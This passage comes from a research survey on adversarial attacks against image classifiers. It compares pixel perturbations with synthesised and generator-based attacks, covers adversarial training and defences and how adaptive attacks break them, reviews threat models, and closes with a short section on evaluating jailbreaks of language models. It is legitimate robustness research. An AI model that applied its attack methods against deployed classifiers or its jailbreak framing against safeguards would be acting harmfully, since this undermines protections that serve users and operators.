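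The classifier adapts by behaving as if the data were more spread out than they are. In a slightly simplified version of the training problem, it multiplies the variance in each direction by

½ + 1/(Lλ) + √( ¼ + 1/(Lλ) )

where L is a number that gets larger as the permitted perturbation gets smaller. With L = 100, the factor is 2.62 for the narrow direction and 1.005 for the wide one. The classifier weights each direction by the difference between the class means divided by the variance. So training makes it rely much less on the narrow direction, and it remains as sensitive as before to changes along the wide one, which is where a code attack moves.

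Code training has the opposite effect. A code change of a given size moves the generator's output far in directions where the data vary a lot, but never off the manifold. If the data lie entirely on the manifold, training on such changes widens every direction along it by the same factor and leaves the directions off it unchanged.

Xiao and colleagues found traces of the same pattern in real networks, which are not linear rules fitted to normal distributions. They attacked networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured how the attacks changed the spread of the pictures. For pixel-trained networks, the spread grew in the directions where the data vary least, and for code-trained networks, in the directions where they vary most.

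One of their measurements fits the theory less well. The theory predicts that an attack does more damage in the directions in which the training pictures vary least. But when they confined a bounded pixel attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to the 500 directions of least variation, the network kept 22% accuracy, compared with 12% when they confined the attack to the 500 directions of most variation.

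### Text, network traffic and malware

If direction is what matters, a defence against one attack should also work against another that pushes inputs the same way. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tests this outside image classification. All its attacks start from existing examples, so it compares two kinds of perturbation, not perturbation with synthesis. But one kind is fast and crude and the other is slow and realistic, so the developer's problem is similar.

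Many classifiers receive a list of measurements of an object rather than the object itself. PGD can alter these measurements freely, so the result may describe something that could not exist. Dyrmishi's later thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Security* (2024), gives the example of a credit applicant whose average number of transactions per month exceeds the total number of transactions. A realistic attack avoids such impossible combinations or changes the object directly, which takes longer. One attack that modifies working Windows programs to evade a malware detector took 45.3 seconds per example, while PGD on the detector's measurements took 0.002 seconds.

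Dyrmishi and colleagues trained classifiers on the cheap attacks and then tested them against the realistic ones.

- For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), training on cheap attacks protected the classifier effectively.
- For text, where the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms, it gave limited protection.
- For malware it gave none, and using more of the cheap examples did not help.

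To look for an explanation, they measured two things. The first was the angle between the directions in which the two attacks moved the same example. The second, which they call aggressiveness, was the distance an attack moved an example, divided by the distance from that example to the nearest one that the classifier correctly placed in the target class. If an attack moves an example by 2 and the nearest such example is 8 away, its aggressiveness is 0.25. For botnets and text, the low-compute and realistic attacks moved examples in similar directions and about equally far. For malware, the low-compute attack moved examples in different directions from the realistic one and a much shorter distance.

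This fits the image experiments. PGD moves an image off the manifold, while a code attack moves it along the manifold, so the two directions are nearly at right angles. A generator can also move an image much further than a pixel bound allows. By either measurement, pixel and code attacks are more like the malware case than the botnet one.

Attacks called "realistic" can also be impractical. Dyrmishi's thesis includes a survey in which 378 people judged texts altered by current attacks. It concludes that these attacks are impractical where people check the text, so a defence that fails against them in an experiment may fail less often in use.

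### Training against a perceptual distance

A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect can train against a broader set of changes. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replace the pixel norm with a distance intended to reflect how different two pictures look. The distance is called LPIPS. It passes both pictures through a neural network, scales the activations of each layer to a standard size, and takes the ℓ2 distance between the two resulting lists φ(x) and φ(x′). The attack looks for a picture x′ that maximises

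(classifier's loss at x′) − λ · max( ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ − ε, 0 )

which allows any change to the pixels as long as the activations stay within about ε of the original's. Unlike latent adversarial training, this never uses activations that no picture could produce, because the attack changes the picture and only measures the activations.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier on these attacks, using 100 ImageNet classes, and tested it against five others: ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, small spatial distortions, colour changes and changes to the JPEG encoding. A picture counted as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all five. The classifier scored 32.5%, although it had trained on none of the five. Classifiers trained on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations scored 12.3% and 0.5%.

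That is substantial transfer, but all five attacks make small changes to a real photograph. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish the set of changes that people can't notice, which their method approximates, from the larger set of all unrestricted adversarial examples. Synthesised pictures belong to the larger set, and most look nothing like any particular photograph in the training data. Even within the smaller set, their strongest perceptual attack reduced the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4% accuracy.

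Training on pixels and codes together also helps against attacks that the network wasn't trained on. Lin and colleagues tested seven such attacks, and the jointly trained network did best against all of them.

| Unforeseen attack | Trained on pixel attacks | Trained on code attacks | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 19.76% | 22.39% | 31.78% |
| Snow | 46.39% | 28.38% | 51.19% |
| JPEG | 10.23% | 0.49% | 14.31% |
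| ℓ2 perturbation | 41.98% | 5.92% | 51.36% |

Code training alone beat pixel training only against fog, which changes the colours of the whole picture. The advantage of training on both mostly held when Lin and colleagues used the original photographs, which the generator could only approximate. On those photographs, the jointly trained network did best against six of the seven attacks.

### Stronger robust classifiers

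The networks in these experiments are weak by later standards. By 2023 the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers withstood about 70% of bounded attacks, compared with 50% for Xiao and colleagues' network. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these classifiers with ScoreAG, a diffusion attack that can alter a given picture or synthesise a new one.

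The two versions differ by a single term. At each denoising step, ScoreAG moves the noisy picture xₜ in the direction

∇ log p(xₜ | y) + s_y · ∇ log f(ỹ | x̂₀) − (s_x/2) · ∇ ‖x* − x̂₀‖²

where x̂₀ is the model's current guess at the finished picture, y is the class that people should see and ỹ is the wrong answer. The first two terms do the same work as in AdvDiff. The last one pulls the result towards a given photograph x*. Without it, ScoreAG synthesises from scratch, and the larger s_x is, the more the attack resembles an ordinary perturbation. With s_y at 48, raising s_x from 16 to 64 reduced the median ℓ2 distance from the photograph from 1.12 to 0.43. At the higher setting, more than half of the altered pictures were within the usual ℓ2 bound of 0.5, so a perturbative attack could have reached them if they kept their labels.

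Kollovieh and colleagues tested the robust classifiers against the version of ScoreAG that uses a photograph. Four classifiers trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 68% to 72% accuracy under a strong form of PGD at the usual bound, and 39% to 48% under ScoreAG. The two most accurate under PGD were the least accurate under ScoreAG. Two classifiers trained on ℓ2 attacks fell further, from about 84% and 85% to 38% and 41%.

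An undefended classifier had 0% accuracy under the same attack. Pixel training therefore protected these classifiers against changes outside the training bound, by much more than the seven points Lin and colleagues measured for code attacks. One likely reason is that this version of ScoreAG stays fairly close to a photograph, so its changes overlap more with those in training.

The figures also depend on the altered pictures having kept their labels. Sixty people labelled a sample of 50 altered pictures, whose average distance from their originals was 0.68, and the majority gave the original label for 94% of them. Fooling a robust classifier may take larger changes, which are more likely to alter what people see.

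The majority of human judges agreed with the intended label for only 70% of the pictures that ScoreAG synthesised from scratch to fool a classifier, compared with 94% of the pictures that the model generated without that aim. Synthesising a picture that fools a classifier but that people still label as intended is evidently harder than altering a photograph to do the same, at least for small colour pictures. Measuring accuracy on synthesised pictures without human judges would count the other 30% as the classifier's mistakes.

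ScoreAG can also act as a defence by using the diffusion model to rebuild each picture before a classifier sees it, which tends to remove adversarial changes. With this step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.25% under targeted PGD and 90.74% under ScoreAG's own attack, so one defence held against both. But the attacker in this test could not adapt to the rebuilding step, and Kollovieh and colleagues note that such defences get weaker when the attacker can. Rebuilding also protects less well against a picture that the diffusion model would produce, because there may be nothing to remove. The projecting classifier of Fawzi and colleagues has the same limitation.

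### A test from 2026

Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested attacks on four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and eleven ordinary ones. One of the attacks was NatADiff, which starts from noise. The table shows the average accuracy in each group.

| Attack | Starting point | Eleven ordinary classifiers | Four adversarially trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.4% | 83.2% |
| NatADiff | Noise | 34.3% | 34.5% |
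| DiffAttack | Photograph | 39.4% | 43.9% |
| Chen and colleagues' attack, 720 queries | Photograph | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| The same, steered towards the classifier's second choice | Photograph | 6.1% | 5.5% |

The adversarially trained classifiers did no better than the others against the pictures synthesised from noise. They did slightly worse against the two attacks that query the classifier directly. The attacker had made each NatADiff picture to fool a classifier other than the adversarially trained ones.

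There are two reasons to be cautious about the matching 34%. First, some of NatADiff's pictures no longer show the requested class, and these lower any classifier's score, whether or not it is defended. Second, the four robust classifiers are variants of Inception, an old design, and are not among the leading robust models of 2026.

According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the classifiers that compete on the main public leaderboard still rely on adversarial training, and certified classifiers often run more slowly or withstand fewer attacks in practice. The paper improves robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by adding images from a diffusion model to the training set and by bringing the classifier's internal representations closer to the diffusion model's.

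Adding generated pictures gives the attack used in adversarial training many more starting points, including some that no photograph provides. But from each one, the attack still changes only the pixels, within the usual bound. Some of the classifiers whose accuracy ScoreAG reduced from about 70% to between 39% and 48% had already been trained this way.

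## Which attack to study for which purpose

Training on pixel perturbations gives classifiers only uneven protection against synthesised pictures, so a researcher can't study whichever attack is more convenient and assume the results hold for the other. The choice has to depend on the purpose of the research. Papers on small perturbations often give security as their purpose. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) dispute this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found that well over fifty recent papers used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random picture from the data and may change it only within a small norm ball. They then looked for real attackers who work under such rules.

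### What real attackers may submit

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example | Given starting input? |
|---|---|---|
| A change that nobody could notice | None found | Yes |
| Any change that keeps the content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter | Yes |
| Anything that looks normal | A banned person wears a disguise past face-recognition cameras and guards | No |
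| Anything with the required content | A spammer designs an image that advertises a product | No |
| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face | No |

The spammer builds the image from scratch, with no original to stay close to, so this is a synthetic attack. The pirate starts from an original, but viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a wide border, and these changes take the picture far outside the usual norm balls. A subtle change may be easier to deny or go undetected for longer, but an attacker who can't make it work will make a cruder one.

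Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) reply in *AdVersarial* with a case that they think fits the usual rules perfectly. Some ad-blockers use a neural network to recognise advertisements by their appearance. An advertising network that wants to evade one must show the particular ad it has, so it can't keep drawing new ads until one gets through, and it wants users to notice nothing. Because the ad-blocker runs on the user's computer, the attacker can study its code. Tramèr and colleagues fooled all seven of the ad detectors they tested. Their example makes a strong case for a fixed starting input, but a weaker one for a strict limit on visibility, since an ad with faint noise on it would still reach the user.

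### The stop sign

A common example in this literature is a stop sign that an attacker alters so that self-driving cars don't stop. Suppose the attacker wants cars to crash at one crossing. Computing a subtle perturbation takes expertise, and the attacker then has to print it and fix it to the sign. It must work in any light and from every angle and distance at which a camera might see it. It may still fail if the car's network differs from the one the attacker studied. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every car.

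If an attacker knocks down a stop sign, the classifier has no sign to classify, so making it more robust would not prevent the attack. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, since signs blow over in the wind and no detector recognises every ordinary sign. If adversarial training makes the classifier worse at recognising ordinary signs, it could make the car less safe.

The same objection applies to synthesis. Song and colleagues imagine a vandal who makes a new stop sign in an unusual font, but the vandal could also just remove the old one. An attacker may still prefer a doctored sign, whether perturbed or synthesized, because nobody hurries to repair it as they would a missing one.

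### Attacks without a perturbation

An attacker can also submit ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Users of a phone app that recognises hot dogs fooled it this way with a granola bar and a traffic cone. If the error rate is e, the attack takes 1/e pictures on average. Wong and Kolter's ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was wrong on 4.8% of clean pictures, and the one they trained on pixel attacks was wrong on 10.3%. The test set attack would need about 21 pictures against the first and 10 against the second.

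Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that raises test error should count as making a system less secure. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees in a separate section. He argues that how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it against other models also matters. The fast gradient sign method produces a single altered picture from each original, so its outputs occupy no volume in the space of pictures, yet an undefended classifier gets most of them wrong.

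Goodfellow would choose a defence by estimating how often an attacker will be present. Lin and colleagues' results show how this works. Their ordinary network was 74.72% accurate on clean pictures and 0% accurate under pixel attack, while their pixel-trained network scored 73.31% and 38.88%. If a share q of the inputs comes from an attacker, the two networks are equally accurate when

(1 − q) · 74.72% = (1 − q) · 73.31% + q · 38.88%

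which gives q ≈ 3.5%. Pixel training is worthwhile if attacks are more common than that. If the attacker perturbs codes instead, the ordinary network scores 0.26% and the pixel-trained one 7.23%, and the threshold rises to about 17%. The case for a defence therefore depends on the kind of attack as well as its frequency.

Gilmer and colleagues also argue that robustness gains under one norm don't carry over to other attacks. They tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST classifier, which resists ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, by altering only background pixels, and its accuracy fell to 0%. In a cruder attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, without using any information about the network, and typically needed only six attempts to cause an error. Later experiments with diffusion attacks found that robustness carried over more, at least for changes that stay fairly close to a photograph.

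### What a norm bound makes possible

*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises these criticisms and asks why so many researchers chose the problem anyway. Its author suspects they chose it because it is easy. One short equation defines the attack, and researchers can work on it without knowing anything about road signs or malware. The results are also fun to read, because a tiny change has an absurdly large effect and people can feel superior to the machine.

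The post is openly speculative about motives, but Gilmer and colleagues report that early researchers chose small perturbations because the problem is easy to define and therefore easy to score. Those researchers meant it as a toy problem whose solution might later generalise.

A dispute over one defence shows how much an exact criterion helps. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used their multi-resolution method to defend classifiers. The defended network takes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the published code. Under a standard set of attacks at 8/255, it kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They suspected that the noise and the rule for combining layers were hiding useful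 gradients. They therefore attacked a version that combined the layers' predictions by averaging them, and they averaged the gradient over many random draws of the noise. When they tried the resulting pictures on the real defence, accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

The first version of their report also had a mistake. The attack ran in stages and applied the bound to the change made in each stage instead of to the total, so the total change could be ten times too large. Stanislav Fort found the mistake, and the corrected attack still broke the defence. Both sides could check whether an attack stayed within the bound by subtracting the original image from the altered one and comparing the difference with 8/255. Without a bound, they would have had to argue about whether each altered image still looked like the same kind of object.

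A proof of robustness needs an exactly defined set of images. For perturbative attacks, a norm and a radius define that set, but nobody has a formula for every picture that people would call a stop sign. A developer could try to prove that a classifier is right on everything a particular generator produces, but the proof would not cover other generators, and it would assume that the generator's images always match their labels.

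The bound also saves a great deal of human labour. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 people and found that all six of the unrestricted attacks it tested on photographs produced noticeable changes. Each rating session takes about 18 minutes and costs £2.70 before fees, at the suggested £9 an hour. Human rating is therefore affordable for a final test but impractical during adversarial training, where one pass through CIFAR-10 produces 50,000 attacked pictures. The study also tried GPT-4o as a cheaper judge, but it reliably flagged the altered pictures for only four of the six attacks.

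Small perturbations are also a minimal test. Since A_p lies inside A_u, a classifier that fails near its test pictures also has unrestricted errors. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness inside the norm ball necessary but not sufficient. The best classifier in Bunzel's survey still fails this test on CIFAR-10. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that robustness matters even when there is no attacker, because a network can beat people on ordinary pictures and then do worse than the least informed person would after a small perturbation. Robustness therefore measures an aspect of progress towards human abilities that accuracy does not measure.

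Fort treats the problem of adversarial attacks as a small model of AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want. People can recognise a tortoise but can't write down how, so they teach a machine with labelled examples. The machine then agrees with them on almost all inputs. The remaining disagreements are too rare for a fixed test to find, but an attacker who searches for them finds them easily. Fort expects the same pattern when people try to convey their values to more general systems. He argues that researchers should solve vision first because it is a more limited problem and already has good benchmarks. In his view, adversarial training only patches errors one at a time.

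The failure of Fort's own defence doesn't count against this argument, and if anything supports his view that the problem is hard. But the analogy doesn't require the disputed image to be close to an ordinary picture. A synthesised tortoise that a network calls a tank would illustrate it equally well, so the case for small perturbations again depends on how easy they are to measure. The analogy is also imperfect, because people agree about tortoises far more than they do about values.

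### A contest without a norm bound

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest meant to keep the scoring strict without a perturbation bound. Classifiers would have to tell birds from bicycles, which is easy for people and which ordinary networks can do perfectly on normal test pictures. Attackers would have full access to each classifier and could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including a photograph, a 3D rendering, an edited composite or the output of a generative model (Brown and Olsson, 2018, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*).

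Brown and colleagues count the pictures that bounded attacks can reach, to show how little these attacks cover. Within an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255, each pixel can take about an eighth of its 256 possible values. For pictures of 229 × 229 pixels, the balls around all 40,152 ImageNet test pictures contain at most about one in 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰ of the possible pictures. (The paper gives one in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴, which doesn't match its own formula.) This fraction is weaker evidence against bounded attacks than it seems, because nearly all possible pictures are random noise.

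A classifier in the contest could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. A single confident mistake would break it. To prevent a classifier from abstaining on everything, the rules required it to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures. Half the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days, and the other half to attackers.

The rules excluded ambiguous pictures, such as a bird riding a bicycle. At least three people would judge each picture, and it would count only if all of them answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The bird or bicycle had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and it couldn't be a toy or a drawing.

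These rules are much stricter than the majority vote that Song and colleagues used, and they would make every accepted error hard to dispute. But they would also exclude real errors. A classifier could have confidently called a sparrow half hidden by a branch a bicycle and still won the prize.

A warm-up came first, with three fixed attacks: 1,000 ℓ∞ perturbations, 1,000 rotated or shifted pictures and 100 ℓ2 perturbations. The scoreboard on the contest's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, shows that one ordinary network scored 100% on clean pictures and 1.6% on the ℓ∞ perturbations. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier that scored 100% on everything. (All these scores let a classifier abstain on a fifth of the pictures.)

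The contest itself seems never to have started. According to a note from April 2020 on a copy of the page at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the organisers were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch. According to Good First Issue's listing *unrestricted adversarial examples*, updated in December 2025, the code was last changed in September 2020. The only results are therefore for fixed attacks, most of them bounded perturbations. Brown and colleagues had warned that such results could mean little. They wrote a "defence" of a few lines that adds noise to the picture and rounds the classifier's scores to 0 or 1. It stopped both pixel attacks by hiding the information they needed, but did not make the network any better at recognising birds.

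*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a later contest that did run. About a hundred teams made 3,007 submissions, and they could alter photographs without any norm bound. In the final, five people judged whether each altered picture had kept its meaning, and five rated its quality beside the original. The winning team searched for the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that would work, trying bounds from 4/255 to 64/255. A bound was still a useful strategy when the rules didn't require one, because judges who compare a picture with its original reward small changes. A contest meant to elicit synthesised pictures would have to show judges each picture by itself.

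### Dropping the bound for language models

Research on attacks against language models mostly doesn't use a norm bound. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards. As Rando and colleagues explain, a bound makes sense for pictures because the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog changes the right answer, so it is not an interesting attack. Harmful instructions are an unacceptable output whatever the prompt, so a jailbreak, like a synthetic attack, has no original input to stay close to.

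Rando and colleagues argue that this shift has made progress harder to measure. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually use another language model to judge the output. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when it is harmless. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge may score almost perfectly and still miss harmful outputs that the judge also misses. Finding attacks is harder too, and human experts still find better ones than automatic methods do, so a failed automatic attack is weak evidence of safety. Defenders also have no precisely defined set of inputs over which to prove robustness.

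Only part of this comes from dropping the bound. Gradients are less useful for text, with or without a norm bound, because text consists of separate tokens. An attacker who synthesises images can still follow gradients through the generator, so the search is easier than it is for text, but the results are still hard to judge.

Rando and colleagues also argue that researchers have little hope of solving the broad problem if they can't solve a narrow, well-defined one. This is their response to the view that the field has finally stopped playing with toy problems and turned to real ones. They accept two reasons for studying attacks, real security and scientific understanding, and ask researchers to state in each paper which one applies. They think a demonstration can be valuable for security even if nobody can define the harm precisely, but for scientific work they prefer exact sub-problems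 like the norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues had taken a similar position seven years earlier, when they suggested presenting work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security.

### Finding a network's mistakes with synthesised features

A developer may also want to know why a classifier errs. A pixel perturbation seldom helps, because on an ordinary network it looks like noise and shows only that an error exists. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) uses a generator to produce errors that people can describe. Its most successful method synthesises a patch and inserts it into a photograph, covering a sixteenth of the picture, with no limit on how much the pixels there may change.

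To make the patch, they perturb the activations inside BigGAN by an amount δ and minimise

the average over x, t and l of L( f(A(x, δ, t, l)), y_target ) + R

Here A(x, δ, t, l) is photograph x with patch δ inserted at location l after a random transformation t, such as a change of angle. L is small when the classifier f gives the target label. R penalizes fine-grained noise, and can also favor patches that look like a real object of some class other than the target. Because the loss is an average over many photographs and positions, the patch can't depend on the details of one photograph and has to contain something that the network associates with the target class more generally.

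The patches worked much better than photographs of the target class. When Casper and colleagues pasted in resized photographs instead, the network's average confidence in the target class was only 0.24%. They also printed ten of their best patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects. The average confidence in the target class was 31%, so the patches still partly worked when printed.

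A patch that looks meaningful may still work through some hidden pattern, so the next step is to use natural objects to test the explanation it suggests. One set of patches, made to get a network to classify bees as flies, contained brightly coloured balls. This suggested that the network associates bees near coloured circles with flies. Casper and colleagues tested this by pasting a photograph of a traffic light, which also has coloured circles, into a picture of a bee. The network was 55% confident that the original picture showed a bee and 97% confident that the altered one showed a fly.

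The pasted traffic light contains no optimised pixels, so a hidden pattern in the patch can't explain the error. The error also suggests a remedy, such as adding training pictures of bees near coloured objects. But the evidence shows only that such mistakes exist, not how common they are. For most of the examples, the team tried up to ten natural objects and reported the six photographs out of fifty on which the chosen object worked best. A person also has to look at the patches and guess what matters in them.

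### Matching the attack to the purpose

Code attacks suit the study of how well a classifier generalises to new but legitimate pictures, since their success follows test error closely, as Stutz and colleagues found. Gilmer and colleagues suggest a simpler test that needs no generator. The researcher trains a classifier on some kinds of content-preserving change, such as rotation, and tests it on others.

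| Purpose | Attack to study | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security test | The cheapest attack open to the real attacker: a perturbation if the input is fixed, as with an ad, or synthesis if the attacker can make a new one, as with image spam. Ordinary inputs belong in the test too. | Attackers use whatever works, and resistance to one attack may not carry over to another. |
| Certification | Perturbation, with a stated norm and bound | A proof needs an exactly defined set of inputs, and a program can check the result without human judges. |
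| Diagnosis | Synthesised features, followed by a test with natural objects | People can describe the feature, guess what the network has learned and check the guess. |
| Study of generalisation | Attacks on a generator's code, or kinds of change left out of training, with pixel perturbations as a separate measurement | Code attacks find errors on pictures that the data could have contained, while pixel attacks mostly measure sensitivity to changes off the data manifold. |
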